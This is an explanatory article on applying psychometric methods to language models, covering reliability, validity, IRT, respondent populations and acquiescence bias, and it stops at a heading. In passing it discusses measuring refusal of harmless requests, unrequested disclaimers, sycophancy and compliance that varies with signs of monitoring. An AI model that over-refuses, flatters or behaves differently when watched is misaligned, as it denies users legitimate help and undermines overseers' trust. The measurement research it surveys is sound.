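# Psychometric latent-trait models applied to the behaviour of language models

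## Latent traits and the assumptions behind measuring them

Psychometrics measures attributes that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, extraversion or anxiety, by inferring them from patterns in people's answers to many questions. Researchers now apply its methods to large language models. Some want to rank the models by ability, while others want to describe their tendencies, such as how cautious they are, how readily they refuse requests and how they describe themselves. The methods rest on assumptions that psychologists worked out for human test-takers, and researchers disagree about how many of these assumptions hold for language models.

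The IPIP-NEO, a widely used personality questionnaire, has 300 short statements that respondents rate on a five-point scale according to how well each one describes them. Sixty of the statements concern neuroticism, the tendency towards worry and other negative emotion. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave this questionnaire to 18 language models in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. A program places one statement at a time in a prompt and checks which of the five ratings the model gives the highest probability. It reverses the ratings for statements where agreement indicates low neuroticism, such as those about staying calm, then averages all sixty to get a neuroticism score. A model might score 2.3, to use an invented figure.

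If a person scored 2.3, a psychologist could say how unusual that was, since *The economics of global personality diversity* (2025) draws on 773,714 human records from this questionnaire. Human research also ties neuroticism closely to negative mood. A model's score is calculated the same way but lacks most of this backing. The 2.3 may reflect a stable tendency in how the model responds, but Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, list several rival explanations: the aims of alignment training (the later stage in which developers shape a model's conduct), the habits of the language it learned from, the framing of the prompt, refusal, or uncertainty about whether a statement written for humans applies to a machine. Refusal and uncertainty are plausible because, across nine recent models and seven questionnaires,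 Shao and colleagues got no valid answer about 13% of the time, and about 27% of the time for emotional stability, the opposite pole of neuroticism. Averaging the remaining answers still gives a score that looks like any other.

So what would have to be true for 2.3 to describe the model, and not just the questionnaire or the wording of one prompt?

### The basic terms

An *item* is one question, statement or test prompt with a scored response, such as "I am the life of the party" or a sum in a school test. A *respondent* is whatever counts as one test-taker, such as a pupil in a school. With language models, the researcher has to choose whether a respondent is a model in its default state or the same model under one persona prompt. The answers fill a table with a row for each respondent and a column for each item.

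The *construct* is the attribute that the test's designers want to measure, such as neuroticism or skill at arithmetic. The *latent trait* is the unobserved number that represents it in the statistics. The researcher infers one such number for each respondent from that respondent's row and assumes that it causes the pattern in the row. People often use one word for both, which makes it easy to forget that somebody still has to show that the latent trait is the construct. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) distinguishes scoring from measuring. The height of the mercury in a thermometer is a score, and we accept it as a temperature because we understand how heat expands mercury. Nobody yet has a comparable understanding that would let us accept the model's 2.3 as a measurement.

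*Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that would recur if the measurement were repeated. A kitchen scale that shows 500, 500 and 501 grams for the same bag of flour gives consistent readings. *Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports an interpretation of the score. The scale's readings have no validity if they are interpreted as protein content. Psychologists gather evidence of validity by comparing tests. In an example from Serapio-García and colleagues, a new depression test should correlate more strongly with an established depression inventory than with a test of English proficiency.

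*Measurement invariance* is the condition that respondents with the same trait level have the same response probabilities whatever group they belong to. An arithmetic problem that requires knowing the rules of cricket violates this condition, because pupils who are equally good at arithmetic will do better or worse depending on whether they grew up with the game.

Truong and Koyejo adopt a stricter definition of validity from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom, under which a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. A test is then either valid or not, and evidence affects only how confident we may be that it is. *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the field by Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), defines a construct in a language model as a systematic pattern in its responses, with no claim about any underlying psychological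 state. This is a sensible guard against claims that chatbots feel anxious. But a pattern in the responses cannot also cause them, so no test of such a construct could be valid on Borsboom's definition.

One response is to drop the claim that a trait causes the answers. *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence* does roughly this, treating the instruments as a practical way to characterise and compare models under specified prompting conditions. But a description alone gives little reason to expect the same conduct elsewhere. Another response is to keep the cause but take it to be some product of training that pushes many answers in the same direction, which need not involve feelings. Researchers could then find a common cause but misname it, since sixty unneurotic answers might all come from training that favours a flattering self-description. There may also be no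 common cause. In what psychometricians call a network model, the items influence one another directly and the score only summarises the result. Truong and Koyejo concede that data are often not enough to distinguish this model from the latent-trait one.

### The classical model and its gaps

The oldest formal treatment, classical test theory, goes back to Edgeworth in 1888 and Spearman in 1904. It splits an observed score into two parts:

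X = T + E

X is the score on one occasion. T, the true score, is the average of X over infinitely many hypothetical repetitions of the test with the same respondent. E, the error, is the difference X − T. Since T is an average by definition, E averages zero for every respondent, so errors and true scores are uncorrelated across respondents. Their variances therefore add up, Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E), and reliability is the ratio Var(T)/Var(X). If neuroticism scores vary across a set of respondents with variance 0.25, and repeated testing of a single respondent gives a variance of 0.05, then true scores account for 0.20 and the reliability is 0.8. Reliability depends on both the test and the respondents. If the respondents hardly differ from one another, Var(T) is smaller while Var(E) stays the same, so the same test has lower reliability.

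The model makes almost no assumptions, so it leaves out most of what one would like to know about the 2.3.

The equation does not define what counts as a repetition. A language model that always picks the most probable next word will give the same answers to the same prompt every time, so E is zero and reliability is perfect. Rewording the instructions may well change the score, and classical theory alone gives no way to decide whether that change is error or a new true score. Steady biases also become part of T, because a model that tends to answer "agree" regardless of the statement will do so on every repetition.

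The equation also has no terms for individual items. X is a total score, and the theory doesn't account for some statements being easier to endorse than others, so scores from two different questionnaires are hard to compare. Item response theory (IRT) does account for this, by modelling the probability of each response as a function of the respondent's trait and the item's properties.

A true score is not the same as a latent trait, because every repeatable number has a true score. For example, the sum of a model's neuroticism rating and the number of commas in its last reply has a true score, but nobody would think that the sum measures anything.

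### Four assumptions that a trait score needs

Inferring a trait from a true score requires further assumptions, the first of which is that *one trait drives the responses*. The IPIP-NEO divides neuroticism into six facets of ten items each, including anxiety and vulnerability. One model might rate itself as calm but easily overwhelmed, and another as anxious but hard to overwhelm. Both could average 2.3 on neuroticism, though that score would describe neither model. The assumption has testable consequences. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows that under the Rasch model, the simplest form of IRT, every pair of items should correlate positively across respondents, so an item that correlates negatively with the rest is probably faulty.

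A trait score also requires that *responses are independent once the trait is fixed*. For two items with responses y₁ and y₂ and a trait level θ, this says

P(y₁, y₂ | θ) = P(y₁ | θ) × P(y₂ | θ)

Among pupils of equal skill, whether a pupil gets the third question right should not help us predict whether they get the fourth right, but it will if both questions depend on the same confusing diagram. The same problem can arise with language models, even if a researcher presents every item in a fresh conversation so that the model has no memory of the others. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that two items can depend on a further shared factor even when no answer can influence another. An awkward double negative in two statements would be enough. The sixty items then provide less evidence than sixty independent items would,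 and the score looks more precise than it is. This failure and the previous one are often the same problem, because if ten of the items also depend on a second trait, the answers to those ten will still be correlated after accounting for the first.

The score also has to *recur when the test is repeated*. Shao and colleagues ran each questionnaire five times per model and language, and the profiles repeated well enough for them to tell which model had produced each one. But the profiles also differed between Chinese and English and depended on the wording of the prompt, so consistent results across reruns are weaker evidence of stability than consistent results from a person tested a month apart. Even a score that recurred perfectly would not show how many traits it combines.

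Finally, *items have to work alike for everyone compared*, whether the comparison is between two models, two versions of one model, or a model and the human norms. Data from Shao and colleagues give some reason to doubt that they do. The share of items without a valid answer ranged from about 2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to about 38% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Some of that gap may come from badly formatted output, but it is hard to believe that an item works the same way in a model that nearly always rates it and in one that often does not. Ye and colleagues raise the more basic question of construct equivalence, which is whether "neuroticism" means the same thing for a language model as for a human. If it does not, then placing the score of 2.3 among three-quarters of a million human scores is meaningless, though comparisons between models might still be valid.

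### Two lines of work

The idea of giving machines psychological tests is about as old as artificial intelligence. In the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote a program that solved geometric analogies from an intelligence test, and in 1973 Allen Newell proposed building a single program that could take a whole standard intelligence test. The label "psychometric AI" dates from the early 2000s. All of this work concerned capability, meaning what a system can do at its best.

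Work on language models extended measurement to dispositions. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychometrics*, argued that models must pick up something like a psychological profile because they learn from text full of human values, attitudes and personality, and that questionnaires written for humans can therefore reveal it. They tested small open models of the BERT family with several questionnaires, including the 44-item Big Five Inventory, and found mostly well-adjusted profiles with low neuroticism. Their argument makes it plausible that models have such a profile, but it does not show that a questionnaire measures it. Serapio-García and colleagues took up that question by testing whether the scores meet the standards of reliability and validity that psychologists apply to human tests. They found that the scores did so for some models under some prompts, chiefly larger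 models trained to follow instructions. The peer-reviewed version appeared in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. However, *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) used the same 300 statements alongside a battery of risk-taking measures and reached the conclusion stated in its title.

The other line of work started from benchmarks, the large sets of questions with known answers that developers use to rank models. The language models are the respondents, the benchmark questions are the items, and correctness is the response. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) credits this set-up to Vania and colleagues in 2021 and Lalor and colleagues in 2024. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, report that IRT with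 adaptive question selection recovered the accuracy of 172 models on 22 benchmarks to within 2%, using between 1% and 18% of the items. They also report that psychometric checks flagged about 9% of the questions in GSM8K, a popular mathematics benchmark, as invalid, and that removing those questions moved one model from ninth place to second.

So the inventory studies aim at dispositions, with tests whose meaning for a language model is in doubt, while the benchmark studies have the better-developed statistics and mostly apply them to capability. Carrying the statistics over is not routine. Truong and colleagues leave safety evaluation out of their roadmap on the ground that the "correct" response there depends on context and values, which makes validity a different kind of problem. (They do illustrate adaptive testing on AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark of 4,985 items, where 31 well-chosen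 items gave 95% reliability. Reliability was never the part in doubt.)

### Why alignment researchers want a number

Work on the safety of language models has mostly addressed specific harms one at a time. Serapio-García and colleagues hope that traits will capture more general patterns and so help predict behaviour across many tasks, including untested ones. Regulation is another motive. Serapio-García says in *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* (St John's College, Cambridge) that setting rules is pointless if you do not know what you are measuring or enforcing.

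Measuring a disposition on a numerical scale would allow comparisons that a list of incidents does not. Researchers could say which of two models is more cautious, and by how much. Developers could check whether a new version refuses more than the old one or whether only the test prompts have changed. Researchers could also plot a disposition against model size and project the trend, provided that a step from 2.0 to 2.5 represents the same change in the disposition as a step from 3.0 to 3.5.

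These uses depend heavily on the assumptions above, and claims about trends perhaps depend on them most. Serapio-García and colleagues gave two questionnaires to several sizes of Flan-PaLM, a family of Google models. On the Big Five Inventory, median neuroticism fell from 2.75 in the smallest model to 2.38 in the largest. On the 300-item IPIP-NEO, which is meant to measure the same trait, scores stayed comparatively stable. A researcher who used only the first questionnaire would have reported that neuroticism declines with scale, although the second showed little such trend.

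## Defining the disposition and choosing the respondents

A researcher cannot tell from scores alone which of the two questionnaires measured neuroticism in Flan-PaLM accurately. The researcher would need to define, before testing, what a neurotic language model does and in which situations. They would also have to decide what counts as one test-taker. Five different models, one model playing five characters, and one model answering five times would each produce five rows of data, but the differences between the rows would have different causes.

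### A disposition as a response to context

A wine glass is fragile even if it spends its whole life in a cupboard, because it would break if something hit it hard enough. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, argue that the capabilities of AI systems and their propensities (their word for tendencies such as caution) have the same structure. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

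1. Capabilities and propensities are dispositional properties, which means that they concern what a system would do under various conditions. A model can have a low propensity to explain bomb-making even if nobody ever asks it to.
2. A dispositional property has a causal basis. Features of the system and features of the situation jointly produce the behaviour, as the material of the glass and the force of the blow jointly produce the break.
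3. The property is therefore a relationship between situation and behaviour, and a single success rate or a single alarming transcript cannot express it.
4. To measure such a relationship, a researcher must hypothesise which features of the situation matter, grade those features without reference to how the system responds, and vary them while keeping the system fixed.
5. Benchmarks, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and most uses of IRT in AI skip these steps, so they do not measure capabilities or propensities.

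The target is the function p(v | π, θ), the probability of a behaviour v given contextual features π and properties θ of the system. For a capability, the relevant contextual features are task demands, such as the number of steps in a sum, and for a propensity they are incentives, such as the reasons a user gives.

Suppose a researcher grades those reasons from 0 (none) to 4 (compelling) across a set of borderline requests. As the reasons improve, one model complies with 0, 10, 40, 70 and 80% of the requests. Another complies with 40% at every level. Both average 40%, but only the first is open to persuasion, and a developer worried about manipulative users would want to tell them apart. Voudouris and colleagues compare such averages to measuring the temperature of tea by dipping in eight indicators, including marked glass tubes, a piece of chocolate and somebody's hand. If five of the eight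 react, the tea's temperature is recorded as 62.5%. That figure would tend to rise with the real temperature, but it also depends on which indicators were used.

The hard part of the argument is that researchers must identify beforehand which features of the context affect behaviour, and Voudouris and colleagues concede that no mature theory of those features exists for AI systems. Some of the features may have nothing to do with incentives. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes a case in which GPT models reversed many of their moral preferences after researchers relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". A curve of caution against incentive may therefore hold only for the format used to measure it.

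Voudouris and colleagues illustrate their method with a propensity for honest answers under pressure. They would vary how far the user justifies the request morally, how urgent or vulnerable the user's situation seems, and whether the conversation contains signs of monitoring. But they would record whether the system gives disallowed procedural advice. This is compliance with forbidden requests, which differs from dishonesty, since a model could give forbidden advice truthfully or refuse and lie about its reasons. The example is a sketch without data, but it shows that a researcher can follow every step of the method and still mislabel the propensity being measured.

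### The case against IRT, and a reply

Their criticism of IRT concerns what they call data-driven uses, in which a program estimates everything from a table of successes and failures. In the Rasch model the log-odds of success equal the respondent's ability minus the item's difficulty:

log(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

An item gets a high b because many systems failed it, and a system gets a high θ because it succeeded where others failed. Researchers cannot tell from either number what made an item hard. Two items with the same b might require quite different skills, and researchers cannot use b to write a new item of a chosen difficulty or to extrapolate to requests that are too dangerous to test. Voudouris and colleagues would approach those requests through harmless tasks with the same structure, much as engineers estimate the strength of a material without breaking it. The estimates also depend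 on which other systems were tested, although a system's capability does not.

This last complaint is weaker than it looks. The equation contains only the difference θ − b, so adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. The zero point is therefore a convention, as it is on the Celsius scale. Programs often set it at the average ability, so adding ten strong models lowers the original models' estimates. But the gaps between those estimates stay the same, apart from estimation error, as long as the Rasch model holds in the enlarged group. If the gaps change by more than that, the items probably work differently for the new models, which researchers can test.

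The circularity is more serious. Voudouris and colleagues say themselves that it is not inherent to IRT, and they mention an extension, the linear logistic test model, that avoids some of it. This replaces each free difficulty with a sum over features of the item:

bᵢ = w₁xᵢ₁ + w₂xᵢ₂ + …

Here the x's could be the strength of the user's reasons and the presence of monitoring cues. The researcher grades these in advance and estimates only the weights w and the traits θ from the data. The weights describe how context changes the responses, and θ describes how models differ when the context is the same.

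A population-based trait can also show whether models that give way to a convincing story about weapons also give way to one about medicine. A curve for one model cannot show this, because the question is about differences between models and requires evidence from many of them. It is a mistake to read the answer as a description of what goes on inside any one model.

### Whether the attribute exists

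*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that a test is valid only if the attribute it measures exists and causes the differences in scores, and contrasts this condition with theories that focus on correlations and the meaning of scores. Lin applies the condition to language models and concludes that good psychometric statistics do not establish what, if anything, a score refers to. A model may endorse a statement about worrying over the future, but human anxiety presupposes a persistent self and a body that threats can harm, and nobody has established that current models have either.

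A latent-trait model can fit the data even when there is no trait to measure. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, by Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, gives an example from Wood in which people toss coins and a researcher records the results as answers to test items. The data fit the Rasch model perfectly. The paper also distinguishes two directions of explanation. In a *reflective* model, the trait produces the responses, as dominance might lead someone to agree that they would make a good military leader. In a *formative* model, the observations make up the variable. Socioeconomic status is formative because a pay rise raises someone's status, not the other way round. Personality researchers often find five principal components in their data and treat them as causes of behaviour, but Borsboom (2006) objects that principal components are formative, so finding five of them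 cannot show that five causal traits exist.

An invented example shows how hard the condition can be to apply. A test has ten requests about weapons and ten about drug doses. One training intervention teaches models to refuse the weapons requests, and another teaches them to refuse the dosing requests. Each works perfectly and affects nothing else. A model with only the weapons training and a model with only the dosing training both score 10 out of 20, but they refuse none of the same requests. Each half of the test satisfies Borsboom's condition, because the training left something real in the model that causes the refusals. The total score does not satisfy it for any single attribute of the models, because it summarises two tendencies, much as socioeconomic status summarises income and education.

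Now suppose careful developers tend to use both interventions. Of 100 models, 40 have had both, 40 have had neither, 10 have had only the first, and 10 have had only the second. Refusing a weapons request then correlates at 0.6 with refusing a dosing request, which looks like a general trait of caution. The ten weapons items still correlate perfectly with one another, so an analysis of the correlations among items could find the two clusters. But if every developer had used both interventions or neither, all twenty items would correlate perfectly, and no analysis of the table could distinguish two tendencies from one.

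The common cause seems to be how careful the developer is, but that makes the test a measure of companies. To find out whether the models have a general trait, one would retrain a single model on dosing requests alone and see whether it also begins to refuse the weapons requests. Adding another hundred models would not help if their developers follow the same habits.

### Three populations of respondents

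The researcher must also decide what counts as part of the respondent. Voudouris and colleagues point out that a fragile glass in a protective box is still fragile, although the box and glass together may survive a fall. Similarly, a product with a filter may never show a harmful answer even though the underlying model is still as likely to write one. A model's "default state" therefore means little until the researcher specifies the system prompt, the sampling settings and any filters.

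When the respondents are *different models in their default states*, the variance comes from developers' choices about model size, training text, alignment training and standing instructions. A table of their responses can show that one model refuses more than another, or that models which refuse one kind of request tend to refuse another, but not how any of them would behave under other instructions.

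Serapio-García and colleagues used *one model under many persona prompts* for their validity tests. In this design, every row of data comes from the same trained network, and the prompts supply most of the variance. If some prompts describe anxious characters and others calm ones, scores on the anxiety items will rise and fall together, provided that the model follows instructions and has learned what anxious people say about themselves. This supports conclusions about how well the model portrays anxiety and how much a prompt can change its answers. It provides weak evidence about the model without a persona, which contributes at most one row, and no evidence about how models differ. The design resembles what Voudouris and colleagues ask for, since it varies context while keeping the system fixed, but it measures susceptibility to personas.

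When the respondents are *repeated runs of one model*, answers vary only through random sampling of the output, and they don't vary if the model always picks its most probable answer. Repeated runs show how far to trust a single answer, but they are useless for finding traits in the usual way, from correlations between items. If the researcher asks every item in a fresh conversation, the answers within a run are independent, so the true correlation between items is zero whatever the model is like. If all the items share one conversation, correlations can appear, but they may only mean that the model is staying consistent with what it has already written.

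### Structure between respondents and within them

A structure found across models need not exist within any one of them. Suppose three models each receive 100 borderline requests under three system prompts. They refuse some requests, answer others with a warning, and answer the rest plainly.

| Model | Prompt | Refused | Answered with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Discourages refusal | 5 | 25 |
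| A | Neutral | 10 | 20 |
| A | Encourages refusal | 15 | 15 |
| B | Discourages refusal | 25 | 35 |
| B | Neutral | 30 | 30 |
| B | Encourages refusal | 35 | 25 |
| C | Discourages refusal | 45 | 45 |
| C | Neutral | 50 | 40 |
| C | Encourages refusal | 55 | 35 |

Under the neutral prompt, models that refuse more also warn more, with a perfect correlation, and a researcher would naturally call the shared dimension caution. Within each model, the correlation is perfectly negative, because the model answers requests it no longer refuses but adds a warning. An operator who discouraged refusals in the hope of also reducing warnings would get more of them. Pooling all nine rows as if each were a separate respondent gives a correlation of 0.76 and hides the reversal.

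The models still differ consistently in caution. Refusals and warnings together come to 30 for model A, 60 for B and 90 for C under every prompt. Changing the prompt therefore changes something other than caution.

Psychologists have the same problem with people. Borsboom and colleagues describe simulations in which Molenaar and colleagues gave each simulated person a different latent structure. A model with one or two factors still fitted the group very well, even when most individuals had some other structure. In real data, Borkenau and Ostendorf found substantial discrepancies between the five personality factors that distinguish people and the structure of one person's variation over time. Borsboom and colleagues conclude that a trait inferred from differences between people cannot, without further evidence, explain what one person does. They imagine Einstein working out the next number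 in a series. He holds the numbers in memory, tries some rules and notices that each number is the sum of the previous two. This account explains his answer without mentioning general intelligence. Similarly, saying that a language model refused a request because it is cautious may explain little about why it refused.

If a measurement model gives respondents at some trait level a 70% chance of refusing, each of them might refuse 70% of the time, or seven in ten might always refuse and three in ten never. To find out which is true of people, a researcher would have to ask the same person the same question repeatedly and erase their memory in between. Borsboom and colleagues therefore consider it impossible to test the assumption that the same measurement model holds for each individual. Language models have an advantage here because a new conversation starts without memory of the previous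 one, so a researcher can compare each model's refusal rate over repeated runs with the probability that the group analysis assigns to it.

### Why sixty models are fewer than sixty

Conclusions about models in general also depend on how many independent models there are. Voudouris and colleagues write that populations of AI systems are small and their members highly correlated. One reason is that many models are adapted from a shared network, called a *base model*, and inherit much of its behaviour. Models from the same developer may have been trained on the same alignment data and follow the same written rules, even when their base models differ. Training data also overlap across companies, because they all draw on the public web and some train on the output of other companies' models.

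For clustered samples, statisticians use a standard correction when estimating an average. With n models in families of m, and a correlation of ρ between the scores of two members of one family, the effective number is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Sixty models in twelve families of five, with a within-family correlation of ρ = 0.8, carry about as much information as 14 independent ones (60 / 4.2). The 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested may likewise be equivalent to fewer than 56 independent ones, depending on how closely they are related. Including related models can also exaggerate the evidence for correlations between items. If one base model learned to refuse both weapons and dosing requests and its developer released ten variants, the table would contain ten apparent confirmations that the two refusals go together, all resulting from one set of training decisions. Statistical methods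 for small samples can make the estimates more stable, but they cannot replace the missing independent cases.

The correction is unnecessary for ranking only these sixty models, because there is no wider population to generalise to. It is essential for predicting the next company's model, but even then the formula does not cover influences shared by all sixty, because these produce no differences for the analysis to detect. Two closely related variants that differ in a single training step add little as independent respondents, but comparing them comes close to the experiment needed in the refusal example, because any difference in their behaviour probably comes from that step.

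## Writing items and separating the trait from response bias

Every item has content, such as a statement about worrying, and a response format, such as a scale from 1 to 5. A model's answer can depend on either. A model that gives 4s and 5s to everything will look like a worrier if all the statements are about worrying, and how the items are written determines whether the researcher can detect this.

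### Kinds of item

Inventory statements, like those in the IPIP-NEO, are the easiest items to score because a program can score the ratings without interpreting any text. But a rating is only a self-description, and some statements describe activities that no model takes part in. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff give the example "I like to go to parties" in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*.

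A situational scenario describes a predicament and leaves the respondent to recommend an action. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, turned inventory statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness into scenarios. Statements such as "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" do not convert directly, because a chatbot could take the perspective of either the user or the person who upset the user. The researchers therefore first rewrote this statement as advice that people who are upset with someone should try to see that person's side. A language model then wrote 16 scenarios for each piece of advice, each with one action that follows the advice and one that goes against it. The researchers kept only the scenarios that all three human reviewers approved. They started with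 260 statements, dropped those with no counterpart in advice-giving (such as "I sweat when anxious"), and ended with 2,262 scenarios from 155 statements.

The model under test answers in its own words, and another language model classifies which of the two actions it recommended. In one scenario, a user has five minutes to buy a discounted trip to Iceland and has checked neither their savings nor their work schedule. Grok 4 advised booking it, while all the human raters preferred to wait. Free-form advice is much closer to how people use chatbots than a rating from 1 to 5. However, Taubenfeld and colleagues instructed the models to commit to one action, so the test cannot record the caution of a model that might otherwise have laid out both options and recommended neither.

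In a behavioural task, the respondent makes choices inside a game, for example between a sure payment and a gamble. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) includes the Columbia Card Task, in which players turn over cards for points and risk hitting a loss card, along with tasks for social bias, honesty and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). These choices are not self-descriptions, but when the money is pretend, a model has nothing at stake. Researchers can also write items about things that models do. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items on habits such as refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested disclaimers.

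### The argument over borrowed tests

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) argue that a personality score means something different, or nothing, when the respondent is a language model. They compare it to the reading from a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm, which may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. Psychologists choose the items of an inventory by checking how strongly each one reflects the intended trait in a particular population, such as English-speaking adults. These strengths, called factor loadings, may differ for language models. The traits themselves summarise how people with bodies behave, so a different set of traits might describe models better.

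They also object that many studies could hardly have failed to find human-like scores. Human averages on one five-trait inventory run from 2.89 to 3.66 on a scale of 1 to 5, so a respondent who answered at random would often come close to them. A model that answers "strongly agree" to everything can come close too. It gets a 5 for "I am outgoing" and, after the usual reverse-scoring, a 1 for "I am quiet", for an average of 3. Roughly human scores are therefore very weak evidence that a model has a personality.

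The case for borrowing human inventories is mostly practical. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, treat them as a convenient, theory-based way to record how models respond to standard prompts, and make no claim about inner dispositions. Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025), in *MindShift*, go further and conclude that their adaptation of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a clinical questionnaire of 567 true-or-false statements, is valid for language models. They gave it to models under many persona prompts. When they added a strong description of a trait to a persona, the scores of large instruction-tuned models moved in the expected direction 98 to 100% of the time. Cronbach's alpha, an index of how closely answers to a scale's items vary together, was mostly around 0.8, as it is for people. But the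 personas supplied the variation in both analyses, so the results are again mostly evidence of how well models play characters.

Another result from the same study better supports using human tests on models. The questionnaire has built-in scales for detecting careless or insincere respondents, and one of them flagged Falcon-7B-Instruct, which had answered "true" to 96% of the statements. Borrowed tests come with known scoring rules and data from thousands of human respondents, so researchers can see where models depart from the human pattern. A new test written for models would lack that history. This is a good reason to use borrowed tests as a first probe, even if one accepts everything Sühr and colleagues say about interpreting the scores.

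### Trait and bias in one answer

Agreeing with a *forward-keyed* item, such as "I worry about things" for neuroticism, indicates more of the trait, while agreeing with a *reverse-keyed* item, such as "I keep my cool", indicates less. Someone high in neuroticism would agree with the first and disagree with the second. A respondent might agree with both because of a *response bias*, a tendency to favour one end of the scale or one labelled option whatever the item says.

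Meyer and colleagues express this in an equation for the rating that respondent i gives to item j:

xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait and b is the respondent's bias, which is positive for a lean towards the high end. The key k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, and ε is noise. Averaging over many items removes most of the noise, so a respondent's mean ratings are approximately

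forward mean: F = θ + b

reverse mean: R = 2m − θ + b

R is the mean of the raw ratings, before anyone reverses the scoring. The trait raises F and lowers R, while the bias raises both. Subtracting one mean from the other therefore removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a model has a forward mean of 4.2 and a reverse mean of 3.4 on a neuroticism scale from 1 to 5. Its trait estimate θ is 3 + 0.8/2 = 3.4, and its bias estimate b is 7.6/2 − 3 = 0.8. The forward-keyed items alone would give a neuroticism score of 4.2, while the reverse-keyed items alone would give 6 − 3.4 = 2.6 and make the model look fairly calm. The two scores differ by twice the bias. If a fraction p of the items are reverse-keyed, the usual score is θ + (1 − 2p)b. This model therefore scores 3.8 when a quarter of the items are reversed, and its score matches the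 trait estimate of 3.4 only when half are reversed.

This works for a single model. To find out whether trait or bias accounts for more of the variation between respondents, one can look at how F and R vary together. If trait and bias are independent across respondents, then

Cov(F, R) = Var(b) − Var(θ)

since a shared bias makes the two means move together and a trait makes them move apart. F and R each have a variance of Var(θ) + Var(b), so their correlation is

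ρ = (Var(b) − Var(θ)) / (Var(b) + Var(θ))

and a little rearranging gives the share of the variance that comes from bias:

Var(b) / (Var(θ) + Var(b)) = (1 + ρ)/2

A correlation of −1 means that only the trait varies, 0 means that the trait and the bias contribute equally, and +1 means that only the bias varies.

### What 56 models did

Meyer and colleagues tested 46 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and ten proprietary ones, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok. Each model answered every item in a fresh conversation. They used 29 instruments, counting each trait or facet scale separately. Five were the Big Five scales of the IPIP-NEO, and the other 24 were questionnaires and tasks measuring risk preference. They also had human data from 20,993 people for the Big Five scales and 1,507 people for the risk measures.

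These are the correlations between forward and reverse means on the personality scales:

| Respondents | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 models | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| 51 models that varied their answers | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 20,993 people | −0.73 | −0.74 | −0.75 | −0.69 | −0.82 |

On every trait, the correlation is negative for people and positive for models. By the formula above, bias accounts for 81 to 90% of the variance between models and 9 to 16% of the variance between people. Five of the models answered every statement with the same number. Leaving them out reduces the correlations somewhat but does not change their sign.

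Bias also affects how consistent a test appears. Researchers usually check consistency by reversing the scores of the reverse-keyed items, correlating every pair of items across respondents and averaging the results. Suppose models differ only in bias. Two items with the same keying will correlate positively, and two with opposite keying will correlate negatively because the reversal flips the sign. Ten forward-keyed items make 45 pairs, all positively correlated. If five of the ten are reverse-keyed, 20 pairs correlate positively and 25 negatively, so the average falls slightly below zero.

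On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between items was 0.61 and alpha ran from 0.85 to 0.96, which most psychologists would take as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was near zero, and alpha fell as low as −0.52 on one behavioural task. Across the 29 instruments, the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with apparent consistency, compared with −0.41 for people. Behavioural tasks followed the same pattern as questionnaires, so replacing ratings with choices does not remove the problem. For example, a model that keeps choosing the option labelled "B" will appear to prefer risk whenever "B" is the gamble.

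To check the result, Meyer and colleagues varied whether models could see earlier items, whether the program read the answer from generated text or from next-word probabilities, and which end of the scale came first. The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 in all ten conditions. Models often mishandle negation, which reverse-keyed items often contain, but leaving out the reverse-keyed items with negation barely changed the correlations on the personality scales.

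Among the open models, the size of the bias correlated only weakly with the logarithm of the parameter count (−0.14 to −0.25, depending on the trait), and none of these correlations was statistically significant. Even a weak decline in bias as models grow can mislead, because it will look like a change in the trait on any scale with unbalanced keying. Proprietary models had less bias than open ones, significantly so for agreeableness and neuroticism.

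### How far the inference goes

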